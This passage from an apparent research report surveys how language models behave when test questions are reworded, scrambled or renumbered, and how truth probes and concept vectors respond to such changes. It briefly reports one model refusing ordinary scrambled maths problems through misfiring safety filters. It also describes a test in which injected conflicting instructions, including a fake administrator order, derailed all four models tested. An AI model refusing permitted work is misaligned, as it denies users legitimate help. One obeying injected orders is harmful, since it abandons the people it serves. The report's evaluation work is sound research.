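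Replacing the dates in a biography might change the person's age at death but not the order of events, so the same document can supply both kinds of edit. When the answers to reasoning questions changed, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious versions. When the answers stayed the same, the changes in score ranged from a 6.0-point fall to a 1.5-point rise, and only three of the falls were statistically significant.

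When a model got a changed reasoning question wrong, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so few of these errors seem to be memorised answers like those in the surgeon riddle. Memory could still have helped with the original articles, because a model that misread a passage about the Apollo programme might still answer correctly from memory, which it could not do for an invented programme. The models also did worse when about half of the names and numbers were invented than when all of them were, perhaps because familiar names led them to recall facts that the document contradicted.

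Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine models, scored 95.7% on the original articles and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. The drop is small, but the model made about 1.8 times as many errors on the fictitious articles. Reasoning before answering did not remove the drop. A version of OLMo 3 trained to reason was more accurate on both kinds of article than a version without this training, but its drop was 2.4 points larger.

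### Designing a paired test

The best design applies both kinds of edit to the same question. *MemoReason* used different questions for each kind, so the larger drop may partly reflect harder questions. HANS, the test of the word-overlap rule described earlier, includes cases where the rule works and cases where it fails, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits by watching a particular model fail, because that would bias the test towards that model's quirks.

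Someone also has to check every new answer. People had to correct almost half of the questions and answers that an AI system drafted for *MemoReason*, and the checking took about two hours per document. Even the original surgeon riddle has a second good answer, since the boy could have two fathers, and a marking scheme that accepted only "his mother" would mark that answer wrong.

Finally, testers should use questions the model cannot have seen. Ullman warned that a published list of alterations can become training data, and passing it is then weak evidence of what a model has learned. Templates like those in *MemoReason* help because testers can fill them with new names and numbers. But new questions can still contain the same shortcuts as old ones, as the MNLI-style pairs did, so testers also need to check whether a simple program can answer them from part of the text.

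## Mathematics problems with altered wording and numbers

Templates work especially well for mathematics problems, because a program can calculate the new answer whenever the numbers change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied templates to GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations. The best models of 2024 solved about 95% of its test questions, but those questions had been public since 2021, so some might have been in the models' training data.

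The researchers turned 100 of the test questions into templates. For each one, they marked the names and numbers that could vary and set conditions on the new values, for instance that the answer had to be a whole number. One problem is about the price of a phone call, and a template for it might read:

A call from a [place] costs *a* dollars a minute for the first *m* minutes and *b* dollars a minute after that. How much does a call of *n* minutes cost?

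If n is larger than m, the answer is am + b(n − m). The first row below uses values from the paper, and the second uses values made up for this report.

| Place | a | m | b | n | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone booth | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 60 | 31 dollars |
| Hotel room | 0.80 | 15 | 0.40 | 45 | 24 dollars |

The answers differ, but the steps are the same.

The researchers filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in the prompt and an instruction to think step by step. Twenty-two of the models had a lower average score on the altered questions than on the originals. The table shows results for four of the models, along with results from two harder tests.

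| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Scores also varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, although every set contained the same 100 problems with different details. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

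The added clauses in the fourth column make a problem longer. In the phone example, the price drops again after 25 minutes, and bills above $10 get a 25% discount. Most models did much worse on these versions, but o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, did about as well as before.

### An irrelevant clause

In the last test, the researchers added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

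Every model's score fell sharply on such questions. Adding eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem to the prompt did not help some models, but it helped some of the weaker ones considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the training data contained similar remarks that did require subtraction. They hypothesised that language models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

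That would explain the kiwi mistake, but so would a reasonable guess about what the question means. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a reader might take the remark as a hint that small kiwis don't count. Pupils might make the same mistake, but the paper reports no tests on pupils. This explanation is weaker for another question, which asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview took 10% off today's prices.

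Even in 2024, the evidence did not support such a general conclusion. o1-preview correctly answered 77.4% of the questions containing an irrelevant clause, and its accuracy barely changed on longer problems.

### How much scores vary by chance

Some of the variation in these scores would occur even if the alterations made no difference. Suppose a model has a chance p of answering any question correctly. The standard error, which is the typical distance between its score on n questions and its true accuracy, is

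√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.9 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will be within two standard errors of the true accuracy, between 84% and 96%. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores will typically be 13 or 14 points apart.

A gap of 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets is therefore unremarkable. The formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points at the model's average accuracy of 79.1%, while the model's scores had a standard deviation of only 3.0 points. The scores varied less because every set repeated the same 100 problems, and a problem that a model nearly always or nearly never solves adds little variation.

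Chance also affects the comparison with the original questions, because there were only 100 of them. Phi-3-mini's score of 85% on the originals has a standard error of 3.6 points, so its drop of 4.3 points could easily be luck. Gemma2-9B's drop of 7.9 points is harder to attribute to luck, because it is more than twice the standard error. A single model would drop that much by luck only about 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 25 models would do so is about 20%, if each model's luck is independent of the others'.

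In 2025, Ivanova and colleagues objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested for significance as if each model's score on the original questions were exact. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that answering a question you understand is not like tossing a weighted coin. A pupil who can do every grade-school problem and no high-school problem will score 50% on an equal mixture, but will get the same questions right each time. By this standard, a model that solves a problem about one person should always solve it when only the name changes.

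This is a good defence of one of their claims. Most of the models ran in a mode that always picks the most probable next token, so if a model gave a right answer for one name and a wrong one for another, the name caused the difference. That is a failure of invariance, even if the spread of scores looks ordinary. But the defence doesn't support the claim that models do worse on altered questions than on the originals, which still depends on 100 original questions.

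### The re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) tested that second claim again in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, using 20 of the original models whose weights are public. To allow for some problems being harder than others, they fitted the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bv + u_j,

where p is the chance of a correct answer to a version of problem j. The number v is 0 for the original question and 1 for an altered one, and u_j is higher for easier problems. A negative b means that alteration makes a problem harder for the model. To see how far b depended on the choice of problems, the researchers refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample from the 100 templates.

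They found a statistically significant change for only 8 of the 20 models. That count is generous because it isn't corrected for testing 20 models, about one of which would show a significant change by chance. But the result doesn't show that the altered questions were as easy as the originals for the other 12, because a test with only 100 original questions would often miss a real drop of 3 points.

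The altered questions also contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding their base-10 logarithms. The kiwi question contains 44 and 58, so it scores 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.40. With 440 and 580 it would score 5.40, since each extra zero adds 1. When the researchers took this measure into account, the effect of alteration was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

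Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for arithmetic mistakes and found few. In Gemma2-9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered questions. But one wrong calculation usually makes the final answer wrong. In a solution with four calculations, the chance that all are correct falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for roughly two of the eight points the model lost.

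Długosz and colleagues then tested the eight models with four other prompt formats. One reworded the worked examples, and another listed the known quantities and the goal before each solution. The other two had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. For five of the models, altering the problems had no significant effect in any of the new formats. The researchers suggest different causes for different models.

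| Model | What happened | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | Altered questions stayed harder when it answered in words, but not when it wrote programs | Weak arithmetic with larger numbers |
| gemma-2b | Altered questions stayed harder with reworded examples, but not when the examples listed the quantities | Losing track of which number belongs to what |
| gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B | Altered questions were harder only with the original prompt | Patterns learned from training data |
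| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy fell in the new worded formats, with many blank answers | Difficulty following an unfamiliar format while solving a problem |

These explanations are guesses from behaviour, and the researchers say that confirming them would require looking inside the models. Still, only two of the 20 models fit the original explanation, that models copy patterns, well. The re-evaluation didn't cover the problems with irrelevant clauses, where the drops were much too large to be sampling error. It also left out OpenAI's models, which had been the strongest in the original study.

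### Scrambled competition problems

New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) kept the original numbers in their *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, and changed only how the text was written. The 13 transformations they used are reversible, and nearly all came with instructions for undoing them.

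Some of the transformations are mild, such as putting "not not" before adjectives and numbers, or swapping words for their opposites and supplying a key. Others reverse the order of the words or mix two problems together letter by letter. In the "horizontal snake", the text runs left to right on one line and right to left on the next, so "Find the least prime" could become:

Find the l
emirp tsae

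The strongest models lost little accuracy, with average drops of 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five open-weight models did worse, with average drops of up to 54% and some scores of zero. All the models did fairly well on the word substitutions, and the open-weight models did worst when a transformation reversed or rearranged the text.

The direction of the snake also affected scores. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran horizontally but 65% when it ran down one column and up the next. Qwen3, an open-weight model, scored 16% with the horizontal text and about 1% with the vertical text. Rearranging the letters breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens.

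Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning depends too much on standard formatting. But a model had to restore the text before it could do the mathematics, and it may have failed to restore it. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, which lengthy decoding could use up. Asking the models only to restore the text would have helped separate the two steps.

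The researchers did isolate one possible cause. They gave models several unscrambled problems in a single prompt and scored only the last one. All the open-weight models were less accurate after working through other problems. In some of these models, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems while the model solved the last one. A long decoding process might interfere with the mathematics in a similar way.

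Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an average drop of 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, so the drop reveals little about its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around them.

The AIME problems had been public for a year or more, so a model that restored the scrambled text might have recognised a problem and recalled its answer. GPT-5.4's small drop therefore shows that it could read the scrambled text, but not that it solved each problem from scratch.

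### Changes of increasing strength

Testing a change at only one level can't show whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on in seven ways, at five levels each. Six kinds of change preserve the answer: paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, longer background text and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the model should say so. After automatic checks, 4,473 altered questions remained.

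Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level k at which

accuracy at level k < 0.8 × accuracy on the unaltered problems.

OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the unaltered problems, so it counts as collapsing at the first level where it scores below 78.4%. The threshold is relative to each model's starting accuracy so that a weak model does not appear fragile just because it scores low throughout.

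None of the four models collapsed under paraphrasing or new formatting at any level. The two strongest, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also withstood typing errors, irrelevant sentences and extra background. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences, and the small model Phi-4-mini collapsed at the second level of typing errors. A model can therefore be robust to one kind of change and sensitive to another, and an average over all seven kinds would hide the difference.

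The performance of all four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild hint to a fake order from an administrator. This is less clearly a failure of understanding. The added instructions were in the same prompt as the problem, so a model may have solved the problem correctly and then followed them.

The unanswerable questions test selectivity because the right response changes when the question changes. The models' success depended heavily on why a question had no answer.

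| Why the question has no answer | Average score for recognising this |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92% to 95% |
| It cites invented evidence | 78% to 90% |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 36% to 74% |
| It refers to something that does not exist | 33% to 67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7% to 8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

When the premise was impossible, the models usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for a final numerical answer. But the models noticed missing information under the same prompt, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. The scores also depend on the judgement of GPT-4o mini, one of the four models tested. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

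### Consistency on easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much easier questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google released in November 2026. In one question, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has a starting question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

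The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The results therefore overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. This selection could also disadvantage models similar to those five.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the top five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%, when they had to answer all four versions of a question correctly across repeated attempts.

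Whether the lower scores are surprising depends on how many answers each family requires. Four answers, one for each version, would be too few to explain the lowest score, although they would give figures that look close to the real ones if errors were independent. A model that is right 98% of the time would then pass 0.98⁴ = 92% of the families, and one that is right 96% of the time would pass 0.96⁴ = 85%. But with an error rate of 4%, at most 4 × 4% = 16% of families could contain an error, even if every error fell in a different family. The model would therefore score at least 84%, and one of the five scored 80.5%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since an error rate of 4.5% would still guarantee a score of at least 82%.

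The measure is called "family pass⁴", which suggests four attempts at each of the four versions, or 16 answers in all. Independent errors would then give much lower scores than the models achieved:

| Accuracy on a single try | Families passed with 4 independent answers | Families passed with 16 independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | 72% |
| 96% | 85% | 52% |

The models' errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families. If the five models averaged 97% on single tries, a family with any errors had between three and four wrong answers out of 16, on average. If errors were independent, that average would be about 1.2. The models could sometimes answer the questions they got wrong, since all five passed every family when Kelly and colleagues gave them credit for success within four attempts.

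Many of those weaknesses involve pictures. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. Rojas reports that misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%. Letting models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. This may be because reasoning can correct a faulty calculation but can't recover a detail missing from the model's representation of the picture.

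In 2024, adding an irrelevant clause to grade-school problems lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points. In 2026, scrambling the text of much harder problems lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 3%. The two tests used different questions, so they don't measure exactly how much models have improved. The idea that language models can only reproduce reasoning steps from their training data has also become hard to defend. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that had no existing solution for a model to copy. However, leading models still sometimes make basic mistakes, such as miscounting the mugs in a picture.

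## Whether representations inside language models survive perturbation

When a language model answers a question correctly but gets a reworded version wrong, its answers don't show where the failure began. The rewording may have removed the relevant information from the representation, or later layers may have failed to use information that was still there. In the Waterbirds networks, retraining the last layer showed that the errors came mostly from the readout. Research on language models has mainly studied how they represent true and false statements.

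### Probes

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes, the small classifiers described earlier, to detect whether a statement is true. They used the following steps:

1. Collect statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run the model on each statement and record h, the list of numbers at one layer above the final full stop. By that point the model has processed the whole sentence.
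3. Subtract the average of these lists, which leaves the differences between statements.
4. Adjust a list of weights w until p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.
5. Keep w fixed and use it to score new statements.

Researchers call w a truth direction. They usually report a probe's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that always scores the false statement higher gives 0.

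### Activation patching

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests for use by copying activity from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then took four steps:

1. Run the model with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and save the activity at every token and layer.
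2. Run the model on the Chicago version, but overwrite the activity at one token and layer with the saved activity.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record how far the output has moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".
4. Repeat for every other token and layer.

Patching had a large effect at the name of the city, at the end of the statement, and at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activity at the end of the statement represents whether the statement is true, so they trained their probes there.

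### Old probes and new probes

A researcher can test the effect of a perturbation by applying a probe trained on the original statements, to see whether the same direction still separates true statements from false ones. Training a new probe on the altered statements shows whether true and false can still be told apart at all. In the following example, two models represent each statement with two numbers, and the old probe uses only the first.

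| Statements | True | False | AUC of old probe | AUC of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both models | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Altered, model A | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Altered, model B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The old probe fails equally on both models, although only model B has lost the information.

Something like model A occurs with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Poulis and colleagues found that such probes had an AUC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, meaning they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both ordinary and negated statements.

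The early probes may have detected association instead of truth. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair Paris with France, but only the first is true. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a general direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. An earlier study by Bürger and colleagues examined only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies two dimensions, which now seems to describe one stage in the model's processing.

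Old probes also give mixed results on paraphrases. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), which studied models further trained on wrong answers, an "honesty direction" had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers lost only 7.2% when tested on paraphrased answers to new questions, but those paraphrases were much milder. They mostly put a phrase such as "To be precise" in front of an unchanged answer. Neither result shows how well a new probe would have done.

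### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on altered statements, so their results bear on whether the information survives the alteration. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The statements came from four collections. The simplest, True-False, contains plain claims about subjects such as cities and animals. The other three pair questions with right or wrong answers.

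The researchers altered the statements in five ways. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, negated the sentences, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged the clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have."

They used perplexity to estimate how unfamiliar each altered collection was to a model. For a statement of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)).

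If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Text that resembles the training data usually has low perplexity.

Two of the three tests used probes on the model's internal activity, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, P(True), used the model's own output. The researchers prompted the model with six examples and a question about whether a statement was correct, then recorded the probability it gave to "correct" relative to "incorrect".

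On the original True-False statements, all three tests had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, and most other models showed the same pattern. The table gives the slope of that decline on True-False for four of the models.

| Model | Neural-network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
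| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to the surface form of their training data, which could explain why small changes in wording affect test scores. They also repeated the analysis on exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form. The probe's AUC started higher on these questions but fell about as steeply, so a correct answer to the original question did not indicate a robust representation.

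The slopes are hard to compare between models. The paper calls them standardised, but a slope between two fully standardised variables can't go below −1, and some on other collections are as low as −5.30. The slopes are safest to read as rough rankings. A flat slope can also mean that a probe never worked, so the researchers left the smallest Llama model, whose AUC started at only 0.59, out of their comparison of sizes.

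### Other explanations for the decline

Haller and colleagues describe their alterations as preserving meaning, but negation reverses a statement's truth value. This hardly affects their conclusion, because the decline came from the other alterations. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the internal probes' AUC, and a new probe can separate two groups equally well whichever one is labeled "true".

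Perplexity is an indirect measure of unfamiliarity. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the researchers checked it by counting how often six-token sequences from the statements appeared in that data. Perplexity was higher where the counts were lower (correlation −0.69), and the AUC also fell with unfamiliarity when they measured it by the counts. But translation lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, at least as measured here, can't explain the whole decline.

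A more serious objection is that the altered statements are harder to read. A model has to interpret a misspelled or rearranged sentence before it can judge whether the sentence is true, and five random typing errors in a short sentence may corrupt the key word. Poulis and colleagues found that the signal also weakens when clean sentences require more processing. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were nearly perfect for single facts about cities, but their AUC was 0.82 at layer 25 for statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. The greater length of these statements may account for some of the drop, but their spelling and grammar were normal.

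The choice of layer could make this problem worse. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for each probe using the original statements, then used the same layer for the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements becomes detectable in later layers than the truth of simple facts. If damaged text also takes more layers to process, the original layer would be too early for the probe.

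Late processing can't be the full explanation, because P(True) depends on the entire network and it declined too. However, the 70B Llama model's representation, as measured by the internal probe, declined much more steeply than the 8B model's, while its judgements, as measured by P(True), declined more gently. The probe may partly explain the steeper decline, since the larger model's representation has twice as many numbers to fit. All ten models are small or old by 2026 standards, so these results don't show what the strongest current models would do.

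### A shared geometry of truth

Marks and Tegmark found much more stability in an earlier family of models. They used simple, unambiguous statements on several topics, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and plotted the representations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. The direction that separated them was often, but not always, the same across topics. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction for both. The 7B model grouped these statements by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

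A direction like this could reflect how probable a sentence is instead of whether it is true. Negation helps distinguish the two. In the 70B model, truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for statements about cities but at −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country was France. A probe that detected only probable text would therefore do badly on the negated statements.

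The two studies are compatible. Marks and Tegmark varied the topic and structure of clean English sentences, whereas Haller and colleagues mostly damaged, rearranged or translated them. A model could have one representation of truth for many topics and still fail to compute it from garbled text.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may have a general truth direction even if a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on others, because the probe may pick up a mixture of general and specific directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as factual, logical or fictional, mostly worked on the other kinds. They did badly when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, with an AUC of about 0.55. But a probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on all of them.

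They could also predict how well a probe would transfer from the angle between its weights w_A and those of a probe trained on the new data, w_B. The ordinary cosine of that angle predicted transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56, where 1 is perfect). A modified version was almost perfect (R² = 0.98):

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)].

The matrix Σ records how the representations vary in the test data. It gives little weight to directions in which they hardly vary, because disagreement between probes in those directions barely changes their scores.

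This defence works against the failures of old probes. It doesn't answer Haller and colleagues, who trained a new probe for every alteration.

A general direction may also do little to produce the model's answers. Ying and colleagues altered the activity of Llama 3.1 8B along different truth directions while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of statement increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones by 0.05 on average on a logarithmic scale, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction may have done worse partly because it also covered cases of agreeing with users, which have little to do with factual recall.

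### Concepts in different formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson compared the parts of a model that produce an answer with the parts that represent a concept in the same way across formats. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models on 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 prompts in total.

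They examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. To find heads that help to produce the answer, they used activation patching. A clean prompt shows a pattern, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?". A corrupted prompt breaks it, as in "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?". For each head, they measured

effect = P(right answer | corrupted prompt, head patched) − P(right answer | corrupted prompt),

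where patching means replacing the head's output with its average output on clean prompts. If patching a head makes "Dirty" more probable, the head helps to convey that the task is about antonyms.

To find heads that represent a concept regardless of format, the researchers compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were more similar for two prompts about the same concept than for two prompts about different concepts, whatever their formats.

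Opiełka and colleagues then added up the outputs of the top heads from each method. The sum for the causal heads is known as a function vector, and they call the sum for the format-independent heads a concept vector. Function vectors clustered by format, and those for antonyms in open questions and in multiple choice were nearly at right angles. Concept vectors clustered by concept, although they kept some trace of the format.

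The clustering of the concept vectors is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the heads for that property. The more informative result is that the two methods selected different heads. In all four models, the methods' top five lists had no heads in common, and their top 100 lists shared between 6 and 39.

### Steering with the two vectors

The researchers next added the vectors to a model's activity to see how its answers changed. Their prompts gave three examples of antonyms, then two of translation into French. When the last word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the effect of adding an antonym vector taken from each of the three formats.

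| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gains with function vector | Largest gain with concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards what look like the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vectors favoured "sweet" every time. In a separate test, concept vectors taken from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms on Spanish prompts, so they don't simply stand for "English antonym".

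Across the concepts, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the format matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when it didn't. Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a task already in the prompt but can't introduce one.

Opiełka and colleagues describe the function vectors as equivariant because they change with the format. By the stricter definition given earlier, equivariance also requires one fixed operation that turns every open-question vector into the matching multiple-choice vector. The vectors for the two formats are nearly perpendicular, which is compatible with such an operation but doesn't show that one exists.

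Patching within a single format might favour heads specific to that format, so the researchers also copied activity between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. The five most influential heads still included between one and four of the top function-vector heads, and none of the top concept-vector heads. Concept heads could still contribute, because patching changes one head at a time and can miss a head whose job others can take over. The researchers suggest that concept heads may detect the task while function heads carry it out, or that the concept heads belong to a backup mechanism.

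### Robustness without invariance

Image networks allow a more direct comparison between robust answers and invariant representations. In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise faces or objects. During training, only some categories appeared in both normal and transformed pictures, such as blurred or rotated ones. They then tested the networks on transformed pictures from every category.

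They measured how much each neuron's activity a changed when they transformed a picture x into T(x):

invariance = 1 − |a(T(x)) − a(x)| / (a(T(x)) + a(x)).

If a neuron's activity falls from 0.8 on a sharp picture to 0.4 on a blurred one, its invariance is 1 − 0.4/1.2, or about 0.67. The researchers averaged this value only over pictures that activated the neuron, because a neuron that is always silent is trivially invariant.

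When only a few categories had been transformed during training, the networks recognised transformed pictures from those categories almost perfectly, despite very little invariance. Part of this success came from using the transformation itself as a clue to the category. If only a few people's faces are blurred in training, blur suggests that a picture shows one of those people, and the networks mistook other blurred faces for them.

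Rotation is a better example of robustness without invariance. Even when the networks were trained on rotated pictures from many categories, they developed little invariance to rotation. They could recognise rotated pictures from those categories, and some neurons had specialised in either rotated or upright pictures. But the networks' ability to recognise rotated pictures barely extended to categories that appeared only upright in training.

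For every transformation, Jang and colleagues found that networks with more invariance did better on categories that had never appeared in transformed form. They found no such relationship for categories that had. A network can therefore learn to handle familiar combinations of category and transformation separately, but it seems to need a shared representation to succeed on new ones. This is a correlation across networks, but it makes sense because a readout that works on a sharp face will also work on a blurred one if blur hardly changes the representation of any face.

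### Predicting failure from geometry

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried to predict failures from representations of ordinary images alone. A network turns the photographs of each category into a cloud of points. The number of directions N that a network needs, on average, to keep P such clouds separate is

N = PD / [Ψ(1 + 1/R²)],

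where D is roughly the number of directions in which each cloud spreads, R is its size, and Ψ, called utility, is low when the network has compressed the clouds inefficiently. If D falls from 10 to 8 and nothing else changes, N falls by 20%, so the categories become easier to separate.

The researchers trained many networks on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, then froze the representations and trained new readouts for other categories. Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on the new task, and the more compressed ones, with low D and Ψ, tended to do worse. A network that represents all cows alike may have discarded details that would help it tell apart two other animals.

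They also applied the measures to published image networks that come in an older and a newer version, the newer always being more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 designs, the measures favoured one version, and that version did better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) on other image collections. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, but that is a weak baseline. The measures favoured the older version in 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing the older one would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), according to the paper's figures.

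The measures did not work for blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures of familiar categories, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. This may be because corrupted pictures require a representation to ignore a change, while new categories require it to keep distinctions that the original task did not need. Chou and colleagues studied only image networks, so it isn't known whether similar measures would predict failures in language models.

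### What robust answers require

A model's answer can stay the same under perturbation even when its representation changes, because the readout can ignore the change, as in the earlier example with four pictures. A network can also use separate mechanisms for separate formats. The function vectors suggest that language models do this for some simple tasks, and the rotated pictures show that separate mechanisms can work well within the range of the training data.

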